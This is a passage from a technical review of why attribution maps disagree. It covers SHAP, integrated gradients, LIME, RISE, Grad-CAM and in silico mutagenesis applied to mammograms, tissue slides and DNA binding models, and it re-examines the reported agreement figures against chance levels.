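The value function is the least visible of the five. SHAP needs the model's output when some features are missing, and there are two common ways to define that output. The interventional version fills the gaps with values drawn from other examples, regardless of the features that remain. The conditional version fills them with values that are likely given the remaining features. Suppose the three motifs in the worked example always occur together, in half of all sequences. The interventional version gives $(0.25,0.25,0.15)$. Under the conditional version, any one motif implies the other two, so each gets an equal share of about 0.22. The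 weaker motif now ties with the others because of a pattern in the data, although the model is the same. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a breast image are not independent.

Axioms have not removed these choices. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cites other researchers' counterexamples to the original claim that IG is the only method with its properties, then proves that IG is unique under four repaired sets of axioms, each within a defined class of methods. The Shapley value is also unique under its own axioms, several of which are nearly the same as IG's. The two methods still give $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ for the same model and baseline.

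### Different questions and real contradictions

In the worked example, occlusion measures how much the output would fall if one feature were removed. IG from zero takes the total that all three features add to the output for an empty sequence and divides it among them. Both sets of scores describe the model correctly, and a biologist planning an experiment could use either. A biologist who intends to mutate only $x_1$ should expect no effect, as occlusion indicates, but a list of the motifs that can drive binding should still include $x_1$.

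Two results contradict each other only if they are different answers to the same fully specified question, in which case at least one is wrong. Suppose a program computes IG from $(0,0,0)$ with only three steps, at $\alpha=1/3$, $2/3$ and $1$. The gradient for each copy is 1 at the first step and 0 at the other two, so each copy gets 0.33 instead of the exact value, 0.5. The error is detectable because the scores add up to 0.97 instead of 1.3. A SHAP estimate from too few samples can also differ from the exact value, and more samples will resolve the difference.

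Readers can also create a contradiction by using two maps to support opposite claims about the same thing. For example, one map may lead a radiologist to believe that the malignancy score depends on a bright patch near the nipple, and another that it doesn't. To make this claim precise enough to check, the radiologist can ask how much the score would fall if ordinary tissue replaced the patch. Once the replacement is fixed, the answer is a single number, which the radiologist can get by running the model once more.

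## How far maps of the same breast image differ

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies that explained mammography models, five of which judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible. A few studies of breast images measure how closely different maps agree for the same image and classifier. Average agreement between two maps ranges from about 22% to 71% across these studies, though they differ in image type, methods and probably the size of the marked areas.

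### Three methods on 56 mammograms

The main measurement of this disagreement on mammograms comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification* (2022). Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan applied LIME, RISE and SHAP to one convolutional network that separates benign from malignant tumours. They took the network's design from a public project on brain tumours and trained it on 2,124 mammograms, cropped to the breast and shrunk to 227 by 227 pixels. It classified 54 of the 56 test images correctly (96.4%).

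The top-$k$ overlap is the share of top-scoring pixels that the maps have in common. For each test image, $k$ was the number of pixels in the six highest-scoring LIME segments, and the same number of top pixels was taken from the RISE and SHAP maps.

| Maps compared | Mean agreement | Lowest image | Highest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and RISE | 28.3% | 7.7% | 52.2% |
| LIME and SHAP | 24.7% | 8.7% | 48.2% |
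| RISE and SHAP | 22.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| All three | 9.5% | 0% | 25.9% |

These figures look very low, but the paper reports neither a chance level nor how much of the image the six segments covered. The chance level of this overlap equals the share of the image marked, so the agreement beats chance only if the segments covered less than roughly a quarter of the image. If all segments were the same size, six would cover 22% of an image cut into 27 pieces and 6% of an image cut into 100. Rafferty and colleagues chose settings that produce many small segments, so the agreement was probably above the level for evenly scattered marks, though by an unknown amount. The chance level is also higher for maps that all stay within the breast than for maps that range over the whole image.

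If three independent maps each covered a quarter of the image, any two would share 25% of their pixels, close to the observed overlap, but all three would share only about 6%. The observed three-way overlap of 9.5% suggests that the methods do highlight some of the same areas. Rafferty and colleagues also saw such areas when they overlaid the maps, along with larger regions where the methods disagreed. The shared areas could arise because the methods all respond to the tumour or because they all tend to highlight bright tissue.

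The choice of six segments also calls for some caution. Rafferty and colleagues tried three to seven segments on 30 other images and found that agreement mostly rose as they added segments. They stopped at six because the average for all three methods first fell at seven. Random maps would also agree more as they covered more of the image.

Rafferty and colleagues compared the order of the pixels using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pixel pairs that two maps rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Over the whole image, tau averaged 0.154 for LIME and SHAP, 0.004 for LIME and RISE, and 0.003 for RISE and SHAP. Only the LIME–SHAP value was statistically significant, both for the whole image and for the top pixels, where it was 0.106. Rafferty and colleagues point out that LIME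 and SHAP both score segments, whereas RISE scores pixels.

Tied scores make even the LIME–SHAP result hard to interpret. The LIME maps recorded only whether a pixel was in the top six segments, so they don't rank the pixels within those segments. SHAP gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so a test that treats a few hundred of those pixels as separate observations will overstate the significance of any pattern.

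Two radiologists then scored how well the maps of ten images agreed with their own reading, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). These scores measure how plausible the maps are to a radiologist, not how faithful they are to the model. Neither radiologist gave any map a 3. Out of a possible 30 points per method, the first gave RISE 11, SHAP 6 and LIME 4, while the second gave SHAP 7 and the other two 4 each. Only the first radiologist's scores support Rafferty and colleagues' conclusion that RISE did best. Both radiologists criticized the maps for highlighting fragments of the tumour along with many irrelevant regions.

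### Comparisons by eye

Methods that use a network's internals also produce conflicting maps. Sengupta and Anastasio (2024) showed this on simulated mammograms in *A Test Statistic Estimation-based Approach for Establishing Self-interpretable CNN-based Binary Classifiers*. Each image had a random lumpy background in place of breast tissue, and the abnormal ones also contained a smooth round tumour in one of nine positions. They trained a small convolutional network to detect the tumour and explained its output for an abnormal image with six methods: gradient saliency, IG, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image).

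The six maps all looked plausible, but they differed. In real mammograms, a network could use many features besides the lesion, and different maps might highlight different ones. This is less likely to explain the differences here, because the inserted tumour is the only designed difference between the two classes. Sengupta and Anastasio presented the maps as an example to motivate a classifier with a built-in explanation and did not measure agreement, so the example shows that such conflicts occur but not how common or large they are.

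More recent comparisons on real breast images are also mostly visual. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied attribution methods to a transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. A transformer processes an image as a set of patches. In their malignant example, all the methods that explain one particular class marked the lesion, although Grad-CAM spread its scores more widely than the others. The maps differed more between methods in the lesion-free example, which Poolpol and colleagues attribute to the lack of a single target. Grad-CAM and a method based on the transformer's attention weights performed about equally well in deletion tests, although their maps for lesion-free scans looked noticeably different.

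*Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* (Mellado, Mayeta-Revilla et al., 2025) describes work on breast ultrasound by Prinzi and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM and two related methods gave visually inconsistent maps, particularly for images the model had misclassified. *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* also compares maps by eye, using Grad-CAM, occlusion and SHAP on four mammogram collections. The Grad-CAM maps concentrated on dense tissue in malignant cases, while the SHAP maps looked less precise and often included soft tissue.

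Jaheen had Grad-CAM, IG and occlusion maps of the same malignant mammograms and could have measured how much they differed, but scored each map only against the lesion outlines.

### Tissue slides and nearly empty maps

Graziani, Lompech and colleagues measured the differences between maps more closely in *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology*, using microscope slides of tissue from breast cancer patients. They trained a network to recognize tumour in small image patches from Camelyon, which contains lymph node sections, and from the breast part of PanNuke, which includes outlines of individual cell nuclei. They compared LIME with Grad-CAM and two closely related methods, CAM and Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM developed from CAM, and Grad-CAM++ weights the gradient at each position separately instead of averaging it over the whole grid.

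Agreement was measured with the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures by local brightness, contrast and pattern and gives 1 for identical pictures. On 200 test patches, every pair of methods scored above 0.6 when the network predicted no tumour, and the maps were less alike when it predicted tumour. The higher agreement for negative predictions is weak evidence that the methods agree, because those maps had low values almost everywhere, and two nearly blank maps look alike whichever methods produced them. CAM and Grad-CAM, which are mathematically equivalent up to a scaling factor, had the highest average similarity, at about 0.8.

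This seems to conflict with the MRI example, where the maps diverged on the scan without a lesion, but the two studies explained different outputs. Graziani and colleagues explained a single tumour output, for which healthy tissue contains little evidence, whereas the class-specific MRI maps explained the output for "no lesion". Scaling may also matter. Graziani and colleagues scaled each method's maps by the lowest and highest values over all test images, so a weak map stayed dark. If a program instead scales every map to its own maximum, the same weak values become bright patches, in places that depend on the method.

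LIME's maps also varied between runs. Graziani and colleagues ran LIME with 25 random seeds, and the maps reached a similarity of about 0.8 only when they divided the patch into about 10 superpixels. But with 100 or fewer superpixels, small changes in the settings still changed the maps, so no setting made LIME both repeatable and insensitive to its settings. A method that varies this much between runs can't agree closely with any other method, which may explain part of the low agreement in studies that include LIME.

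### Does agreement show that the maps are right?

The highest figures come from Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*. The study used 2,847 patches of 96 by 96 pixels from the Camelyon slides, all containing breast cancer that had spread to a lymph node. Costa da Silva explained three networks with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP and two versions of LIME. One version averages the maps from three segmentation algorithms, and the other adds up maps from seven regular grids of squares. After a cut-off had turned each map into marked and unmarked pixels, the Dice coefficients between methods were as follows, averaged over patches and networks:

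| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | LIME, averaged | LIME, square grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | | | |
| LIME, averaged | 0.60 | 0.71 | | |
| LIME, square grids | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 | |
| SHAP | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Costa da Silva argues that methods with different theoretical foundations are unlikely to highlight the same regions by accident, and that their agreement therefore suggests those regions influenced the networks' decisions. This is reasonable, but the maps could agree for several other reasons.

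Chance is one of them. If the marked areas are equal in size, these Dice coefficients are on the same scale as the 22 to 28% found by Rafferty and colleagues. Neither study reports how much of the image its maps marked, so the next table applies Han and Kim's correction, which sets chance to 0 and a perfect match to 1, at three possible levels of coverage. The corrected values differ greatly between these levels.

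| Share of the image marked | Rafferty and colleagues, range over pairs | Costa da Silva, range over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.49 to 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| 50% | below 0 | 0.04 to 0.42 |

If the mammogram maps marked 5% of the image and the lymph node maps 50%, the two studies would have found broadly similar agreement. Large marked areas are plausible in the lymph node study because Costa da Silva set the cut-off with Otsu's method, which divides the pixels into two groups whose scores are as uniform as possible within each group, even when the map has no distinct peak. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cut-off falls at 0.5 and half of the patch is marked, so the chance level is 0.5. The spatial comparisons also excluded the patches with the smallest marked areas, those where fewer than 5% of pixels passed the cut-off.

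Chance alone probably can't account for the best pairs, since random maps would have to cover 71% of the patch to reach a Dice coefficient of 0.71. But the maps may tend to highlight the same positions regardless of the tissue. A patch in this collection counts as positive only if there is tumour in its central square of 32 by 32 pixels, one ninth of the area, so a method can increase its agreement with others just by highlighting the middle. Graziani and colleagues found that CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produced diffuse maps around the centre of the image even after they had replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. A simple control would be to compare the Grad-CAM++ map of one patch with the LIME map of another. Any overlap would reflect the size of the maps and the positions they usually highlight, not the tissue.

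Coarse resolution explains less of the agreement between maps than it first appears to. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ read the same inner layer, and the networks in this study shrink an image 16- to 32-fold before that layer. A patch fed in at its original size would leave a grid of only 6 by 6 or 3 by 3 cells, on which two smooth blobs could easily overlap. If coarseness were the main cause, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ should agree most, but they reach only 0.62. SHAP has the finest maps, yet its agreement with Grad-CAM++ is 0.68. The lowest figure, 0.52, is between Grad-CAM and the square-grid LIME, and Costa da Silva attributes it to the coarseness of both.

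Even if several methods agree more than chance would predict, the network may not use the region they agree on. The methods could all highlight crowded, dark nuclei because these stand out in the image. Graziani and colleagues tested for this by comparing a trained network with an untrained one. The trained network's maps overlapped cancerous nuclei most, but the untrained network's maps overlapped them nearly as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test was imprecise, because the maps marked an average of 60% of the pixels in positive images. Costa da Silva's study includes separate deletion tests but has no such control for the agreement between methods.

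Some evidence from another field suggests that predictions are more often correct when attribution methods agree. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood smears, reports an average Jaccard index of 0.58 between maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, equivalent to a Dice coefficient of about 0.73. The share of correct species predictions rose from 73.8% with no supporting methods to 89.5% with three. Agreement added only modestly to what the model's own confidence already indicated. Agreement may simply be higher on easy images, where the parasite is distinct and the model is usually right, which would not mean that the shared region caused the prediction.

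### What makes breast images difficult

Attribution methods also disagree on ordinary photographs. *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques* (2026) found only marginal overlap between the top 10% of pixels in different methods' maps of cats and dogs. Grad-CAM mostly marked the face, while LIME marked the face, the body and parts of the background. Breast images have additional features that make disagreement more likely.

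Lesions are small compared with the areas that the maps mark, so two maps can have a low overlap even when both include the whole lesion. In Jaheen's mammograms the median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. Suppose two maps each mark 5.2% of a breast, including the whole of such a lesion, and scatter the rest of their marks at random. The lesion makes up a quarter of each map, and chance adds about 3 percentage points, so the overlap is 28%. Rafferty and colleagues obtained the same figure for LIME and RISE, but their radiologists saw only fragments of tumour in the maps, so this example does not describe their study. Only a comparison with the lesion outline would show whether a low overlap comes from disagreement about the lesion or from marks outside it.

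The same lesion also appears at different sizes on different maps. Given the typical breast area in Jaheen's data, a lesion covering 1.3% of the breast measures roughly 2 cm², about six of the 6-mm cells in the Grad-CAM grid, so Grad-CAM can show it only as a blob with blurred edges. The 12.5-mm occlusion window lowers the malignancy score whenever it covers enough of the lesion, so the marked area can extend into the surrounding tissue. IG scores individual pixels and can produce a scatter of dots. If an analyst takes the same number of top pixels from each map, the blob and the dots will have few pixels in common even when both centre on the same spot.

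Shrinking the image makes this worse. Mellado and colleagues warn that small findings such as microcalcifications can disappear when a mammogram is reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many standard networks. The mammograms in their main dataset averaged 2,647 by 3,387 pixels, so each pixel of the reduced image would replace about 180 original pixels. If the reduction erases a speck of calcium, the speck can't influence the prediction, and a faithful map won't mark it.

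Segmentation also limits LIME and SHAP maps. Each segment gets a single score, so a segment larger than the lesion gives the healthy tissue around it the same score, and one that crosses the lesion's edge groups part of the lesion with the background. Rafferty and colleagues chose small segments partly to avoid this. Large areas of uniform tissue cause a different problem. When tumour filled a lymph node patch, Costa da Silva's LIME maps had low scores throughout, while the Grad-CAM++ and SHAP maps had higher ones. Costa da Silva attributes the low LIME scores to the lack of contrast between hidden and visible areas. Saturation would have the same effect, since plenty of tumour stays visible when one part is hidden.

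The maps also conflict because the methods treat the black area around the breast differently. IG with a black baseline always scores it zero. RISE hides pixels by turning them black, then scores each pixel by the average output over the runs that leave it visible. Hiding a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so a background pixel far from the breast scores roughly the average output over all runs. That score is middling, but higher than that of any tissue whose visibility lowers the output. Rafferty and colleagues found that RISE generally gave the background medium importance. The formula alone would produce this result, though they attributed it to irregular breast shapes. On some irregularly shaped breasts, all three of their methods ranked parts of the background among the most important areas.

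Some predictions from mammograms don't depend on a lesion. Pesapane and colleagues note that signs of cancer can be spread over several places or both breasts, and that some, such as a distortion of the tissue's normal structure, have no clear outline. They describe Klanecek and colleagues' study of a model that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer. For cancers up to about a year away, the attributions resembled lesion markings, but for those more than three years away, they reflected general characteristics of the breast, such as its density. When the evidence is this spread out, two methods can mark different patches of tissue that both contributed to the score.

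## How far attributions on the same DNA sequence differ

When Zhou and colleagues ran five attribution methods on models of protein binding, no two methods ranked the letters of a DNA sequence in a closely similar order. They disagreed even though attribution maps should be easier to compare on DNA than on mammograms, since most methods can score the same units, the letters, and databases give the exact coordinates of many binding sites. The study's figures overstate the disagreement in some respects, but even two methods that should be almost equivalent still differ.

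### Five proteins, three models, five methods

The binding data come from ENCODE, a public catalogue of functional elements in the human genome. Zhou and colleagues chose five transcription factors from it to probe different weaknesses. They included CTCF and MAX as easy cases, reasoning that both bind long motifs with a strong signal. SP1 binds in stretches rich in G and C, and TBP binds at AT-rich promoters, where the copying of a gene begins. A network could recognize a typical target of either factor from its letter frequencies without learning the motif. GATA1 tests spatial precision because its motif is only about six letters long and often imperfect.

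MAX may not be an easy case. The core of its motif is CACGTG, the same six letters that its partner MYC binds, so finding it is more like finding the GATA1 motif than the 19-letter CTCF motif.

Each positive sequence is centred on the point of strongest measured binding. The negatives come from regions without a binding signal and match the positives in chromosome and length. There were about 289,000 training sequences and 11,500 test sequences. All the test sequences came from chromosome 9, which was left out of training. The known binding sites come from UniBind, a database of sites with experimental support.

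Zhou and colleagues trained three existing DNA models on this task: DNABERT-2, a transformer; HyenaDNA, which uses long convolutions; and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), a hybrid. NTv3 was the most accurate, at 85% to 95% depending on the factor. DNABERT-2 reached 58.7% on MAX, little better than chance if half the sequences are positive. The averages include its attribution maps for MAX, even though it had learned very little about that factor.

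The five attribution methods are DeepLIFT, IG, ISM, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian. The Categorical Jacobian changes the letter at one position and records how the model's predicted letter probabilities shift at every other position. This gives a grid with one value for each pair of positions. Zhou and colleagues averaged the absolute values over each position's partners to get one score per position.

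### What the agreement figures mean

Averaged over models and factors, the highest Spearman correlation that Zhou and colleagues found between two methods was 0.373, for ISM and LIME, and the lowest was −0.021, for IG and the Categorical Jacobian. The highest Jaccard index between two methods' top 20 letters was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and IG. On one CTCF sequence, IG put almost all of the attribution into a single sharp peak, ISM produced a few isolated peaks, and LIME gave a noisy signal across the whole sequence. Most of the 3,575 papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed used only one method, which cannot reveal such differences.

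The Jaccard index of 0.494 corresponds to about 13 shared letters out of 20, or almost two thirds, although Zhou and colleagues read it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

The paper calls the sequences "fixed-length" without giving the length $L$, so the chance level of the Jaccard index can only be expressed in terms of $L$. Two random sets of 20 letters share $400/L$ letters on average, which makes the chance level about $10/(L-10)$.

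| Length of sequence | Letters shared by chance | Chance level of Jaccard index | Spearman correlation if only the top 20 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.053 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.06 |

At any of these lengths, DeepLIFT and IG agree far more than random maps do. A shared concentration in the middle of the sequence doesn't explain this agreement. If each map's top 20 letters were scattered at random over the central 100, the two maps would share four letters on average, for an index of 0.11.

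The last column shows how little Spearman's correlation depends on the letters that matter most. Suppose two maps have exactly the same top 20 letters, and each orders the remaining $m=L-20$ letters at random. The top letters add almost nothing to the sum of squared rank differences, and the others add $m(m^2-1)/6$ on average, so

$$\rho\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{20}{L}\right)^3.$$

In a sequence of 500 letters, two maps could therefore agree completely about a motif and still have a rank correlation of 0.12. The correlations in the benchmark mostly measure whether the methods rank the unimportant letters in the same order. Few biologists would care about that order, although someone ranking mutations across a whole region might.

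The Jaccard index has a different problem with short motifs, because the top 20 letters have to include some from outside the motif. If two maps both rank the six letters of a GATA1 motif first and then choose 14 unrelated letters each, they share 6 of 34 distinct letters, and the index is 0.18. If they both rank all the letters of a 19-letter CTCF motif first and differ only in the last letter, the index is 0.90. An average over five factors with motifs of different lengths mixes these two situations. A fairer cut-off would be the length of each factor's motif.

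### Deleting letters and finding known sites

Low agreement can't show which method is wrong, so Zhou and colleagues also tested faithfulness. In their deletion test, a program replaces letters with the neutral symbol N, starting with the highest-scoring one, and tracks the predicted probability of binding. A faithful ranking should make the probability fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts with all letters masked and restores them in the same order, so a large area is better.

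For CTCF sequences and NTv3, ISM produced the steepest fall, followed by LIME and IG, while DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian produced the slowest. The methods separated mostly within the first 20 to 50 letters. Across the five factors, however, IG usually had the smallest deletion area and the largest insertion area, though results varied widely between sequences. This difference may reflect the trade-off that Ancona and colleagues found between occlusion and IG on handwritten digits. The area under the whole curve depends more on later deletions than the steepness of the initial drop does.

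For SP1 and TBP, the deletion areas were close to 1 for every method, meaning that the predicted probability stayed high as letters were masked. Zhou and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reliably identified what drove the predictions. Alternatively, the predictions may not have depended on any small set of letters. If a network recognizes an SP1 target because the whole sequence is rich in G and C, masking a few dozen letters in any order will leave plenty of evidence. A curve for letters masked in random order would have helped by showing how fast the prediction falls without any guidance, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

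The comparison with known sites has the same ambiguity. For each sequence with a site in UniBind, Zhou and colleagues took the motif-length stretch of the attribution map with the highest total score and measured how much of the site it covered. The table gives the typical result for NTv3 next to figures calculated from the dataset sizes. The third column is the accuracy a model would reach if it called only sequences with one of these known sites positive, assuming half of all sequences are positive and no negative contains a site.

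| Factor | Share of all sequences with a known site | Accuracy from known sites alone | Accuracy of NTv3 | Median overlap of map and site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 41% | 91% | 95.0% | above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 35% | 85% | 94.1% | mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| MAX | 26% | 76% | 88.5% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 11% | 61% | 87.2% | near 0 |
| TBP | 5% | 55% | 85.3% | near 0 |

The CTCF maps are fair, and on many sequences they are close to a perfect match. The middling scores for GATA1 and MAX are well above chance, because a 10-letter stretch placed at random in 500 letters covers only about 2% of a 10-letter site on average. Middling scores can also come from near misses. A map whose best stretch is shifted four letters from a six-letter motif scores 0.33, though it points a biologist to nearly the right place. The Categorical Jacobian did worst on GATA1, with a median near zero.

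The overlap falls in the same order as the share of sequences with a known site. For TBP, NTv3 was about 30 percentage points more accurate than the known sites alone would allow, so it must have learned other cues. This is biologically plausible because most human promoters lack the TATA box, the motif that TBP binds. UniBind probably misses some real sites. The maps were also scored only on sequences with a known site, where the network could still have used the motif, but cues that work on the other positives, such as letter composition, would usually be present in these sequences too.

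Zhou and colleagues suggest that letter composition confounds the explanations for SP1 and TBP. The evidence fits equally well if the networks themselves rely on composition and the maps correctly show this, which would make the maps implausible but faithful. Shuffling the letters of an SP1 target would help distinguish these possibilities, because a network that relies only on composition should still predict binding.

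### Disagreement that the design could create

The Categorical Jacobian measures how strongly the model's prediction of one letter depends on the other letters, whether or not this is related to binding, while the other four methods explain the binding prediction. In a repeat such as ACACACAC, each letter is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the scores could be high even if the repeat has no effect on the binding prediction. The Categorical Jacobian can therefore differ from IG without contradicting it. Four of the ten pairs include the Categorical Jacobian, and one of these has the lowest correlation. Leaving the method out would remove that value but not the two highest, 0.373 and 0.494, which both come from pairs without it.

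DNABERT-2 can add to the disagreement because it reads DNA in multi-letter chunks whose boundaries, as Zhao and colleagues point out, need not match those of motifs. Suppose that each chunk has five letters and that one method scores whole chunks while another scores letters. If the letter map marks a 20-letter site and the nearest four chunks are shifted by two letters, the maps share 18 letters and their Jaccard index is 0.82 instead of 1. For a six-letter motif that straddles two chunks, the best six-letter stretch of the chunk map may cover only four of the motif's letters. These losses are noticeable but far too small to explain overlaps near zero. ISM can also differ from the other methods because changing one letter may redraw the chunks around it and give the model a rather different input. However, Zhou and colleagues report low agreement for all three models, including HyenaDNA,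 which reads single letters, so chunks cannot be the whole explanation.

Dropping the signs can raise or lower the measured agreement. For example, if one map scores four letters 3, 1, −1 and −3 and another scores them 5, 3, 1 and −1, the order is identical and the rank correlation is 1, but with absolute scores it falls to 0.24. If the second map instead reverses every sign in the first, the two disagree on whether each letter helps or hinders binding and their correlation is −1, but their absolute scores match perfectly. The benchmark could therefore understate some disagreements and overstate others.

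Zhou and colleagues also don't name the baselines they used for DeepLIFT and IG. These two methods had the most similar top letters, as Koenen and Wright's results would lead us to expect if both used the same baseline. The variation in LIME's maps between runs is also unknown, so some of LIME's disagreement with other methods may be sampling noise.

None of these choices obviously accounts for the whole gap. For one pair of methods, ISM and the gradient, we can estimate more cleanly how much comes from convention, because a short derivation connects them on DNA.

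### From gradients to in silico mutagenesis

Let $g_{l,b}$ be the gradient for letter $b$ at position $l$, and let $b_0$ be the letter that is actually there. Replacing $b_0$ with $b$ changes one cell of the grid from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If the output changed in a straight line over that step, the ISM score would be

$$\mathrm{ISM}_l(b)\approx g_{l,b}-g_{l,b_0}.$$

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, used this formula to estimate a whole ISM map from one gradient calculation. To get a single importance score per position, they averaged the ISM scores of all four letters, counting the unchanged letter as 0, and reversed the sign:

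$$a_l=-\frac14\sum_b \mathrm{ISM}_l(b)\approx g_{l,b_0}-\frac14\sum_b g_{l,b}$$

The right-hand side is the gradient after a correction that Majdandzic and colleagues derived from geometry. Sasse and colleagues showed that this corrected gradient is also an estimate of ISM.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose the gradient for A, C, G and T is again (5, 6, 5, 4), but the letter at that position is C. Gradient times input scores the position 6, and the correction lowers this to 1. A second position, also a C, has the gradient (−1, 2, −1, 0). Its column mean is zero, so it scores 2 with or without the correction. The uncorrected map ranks the first position higher, while the corrected map and the straight-line estimate of ISM rank the second higher. An analyst who compared the uncorrected map with an ISM map would find a conflict here only because the column mean had not been subtracted.

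How often this happens depends on the angle between the gradient and the directions that real sequences allow. This angle is about 82 degrees for the first position. Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 30 degrees at 20–40% of positions and above 45 degrees at 10–20%. At 30 degrees, the meaningless part of the gradient is half as long as the whole gradient. The correction changed scores most where all four gradients at a position had the same sign. On artificial sequences with planted motifs, it brought the maps from gradient saliency, IG and two related methods closer to the ground truth.

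However, many large angles fell on letters with low scores, where the correction makes little visible difference. Majdandzic and colleagues also say that the correction cannot remove other sources of noise. The angles depended strongly on the random values used to start training, with larger values producing larger angles, so two networks with similar accuracy can need different amounts of correction.

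Sasse and colleagues measured how much the estimates still disagree with ISM. Their network predicts how accessible a 251-letter stretch of mouse DNA is in 81 types of immune cell. They compared the estimates with the true ISM scores for 9,158 stretches from a chromosome held out of training, which gave 741,798 pairs of maps. The average Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, was 0.70, and 87% of the pairs reached 0.6. The estimates were consistently closer to ISM than the raw gradients were.

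A correlation of 0.70 means that the two maps share only about half of their variation ($0.7^2=0.49$), even though both now estimate the effect of changing one letter. The remaining difference comes from the straight-line assumption. A gradient gives the slope of the output for an infinitesimally small change, while ISM replaces the whole letter, and the slope can change along the way.

The network's training history supports this explanation. The correlation peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the training data and had fallen to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the predictions were most accurate. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network first learned effects that simply add up and then learned interactions between letters, which a gradient at one point can't capture. One change to the training procedure raised the correlation to 0.82 but made the predictions less accurate. If Sasse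 and colleagues are right, some of the conflict between gradients and ISM arises because the network learns interactions that improve its predictions.

Retraining the network changed the maps more than replacing ISM with its estimate did. Sasse and colleagues trained the same network from four random starting points. The ISM maps of different networks had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.70 between ISM and its estimate on the same network. They argue that the estimate is therefore good enough to study what a network has learned. It is also faster, taking 0.75 seconds for ten sequences of 20,000 letters, compared with 6,127 seconds for ISM.

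The 0.70 from Sasse and colleagues isn't directly comparable to the 0.373 that Zhou and colleagues found for their closest pair of methods. The first is a Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the tall peaks, while the second is a Spearman correlation, which gives every background letter equal weight. Sasse and colleagues also kept the signs of the scores and compared scores for all four letters at each position. Their two methods can both miss saturated features, and so can agree there because they make the same error.

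ISM scores also depend on how the analyst summarizes the three possible changes at a position. If they move the prediction by +2, −2 and 0, the mean is zero and the largest absolute change is 2. The same predictions would therefore make the position look unimportant if the analyst used the mean, but put it near the top of the list if the analyst used the largest absolute change.

### Gene data that are not sequences

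Many genetic models take a table of values as input instead of a stretch of DNA. Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026), in *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*, trained networks to assign people to one of 24 populations from 229,986 single-letter variants. They applied gradient saliency, IG, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, then shuffled the values of each variant among the test subjects, starting with the variants that scored highest. With every method, accuracy fell much faster than when they shuffled variants in random order, and the area under the accuracy curve was less than a twelfth as large. Gradient saliency did worst, with an area over 5.5 times that of the other methods.

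Part of this difference may again come from convention. Gradient saliency usually has no sign, so its top variants include some that count against the predicted population. The other three methods rank supporting variants first and opposing ones last. Shuffling variants in that order removes the support and leaves the opposition, which should change the prediction sooner. The experiment shows that all four methods found variants the networks used, but it doesn't show how much their lists overlapped.

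Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) found sharper differences in a breast cancer study, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*. They trained a graph neural network classifier on the activity of genes in 1,222 samples. Each gene is a point in a network of known protein interactions, and each layer of the model adds up the values of a gene's neighbours. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 89.7%.

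Higgins and colleagues then asked whether the attributions were concentrated around four well-known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, which are all hubs (genes with many connections). They compared gradient saliency, IG, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the network that is enough to preserve the prediction. The enrichment ratio in the table compares the attribution in a hub's immediate neighbourhood with the background. The AUC is the probability that a random gene from the neighbourhood outscores a random gene from outside it, so chance is 0.5.

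| Method | Enrichment ratio, range over four hubs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 4.4 to 11.2 | about 0.3 |
| Gradient saliency | about 2 | about 0.6 |
| LRP | 1.6 to 2.9 | about 0.4 |
| GNNExplainer | below 0.3 | about 0.4 |

IG concentrated its scores near the hubs, and gradient saliency spread them more widely. Higgins and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between local concentration and global ranking, but that understates how poorly IG ranked the genes, since its AUC is below chance. Scores can be concentrated near the hubs and still give a low AUC if a few neighbours score very high and the rest very low. For example, if three of a hub's ten neighbours score 20, the other seven score 0, and every gene elsewhere scores 1, the enrichment ratio is 6 and the AUC is 0.3. IG therefore picked out some genes near each hub but ranked most of the neighbourhood below a typical gene from outside.

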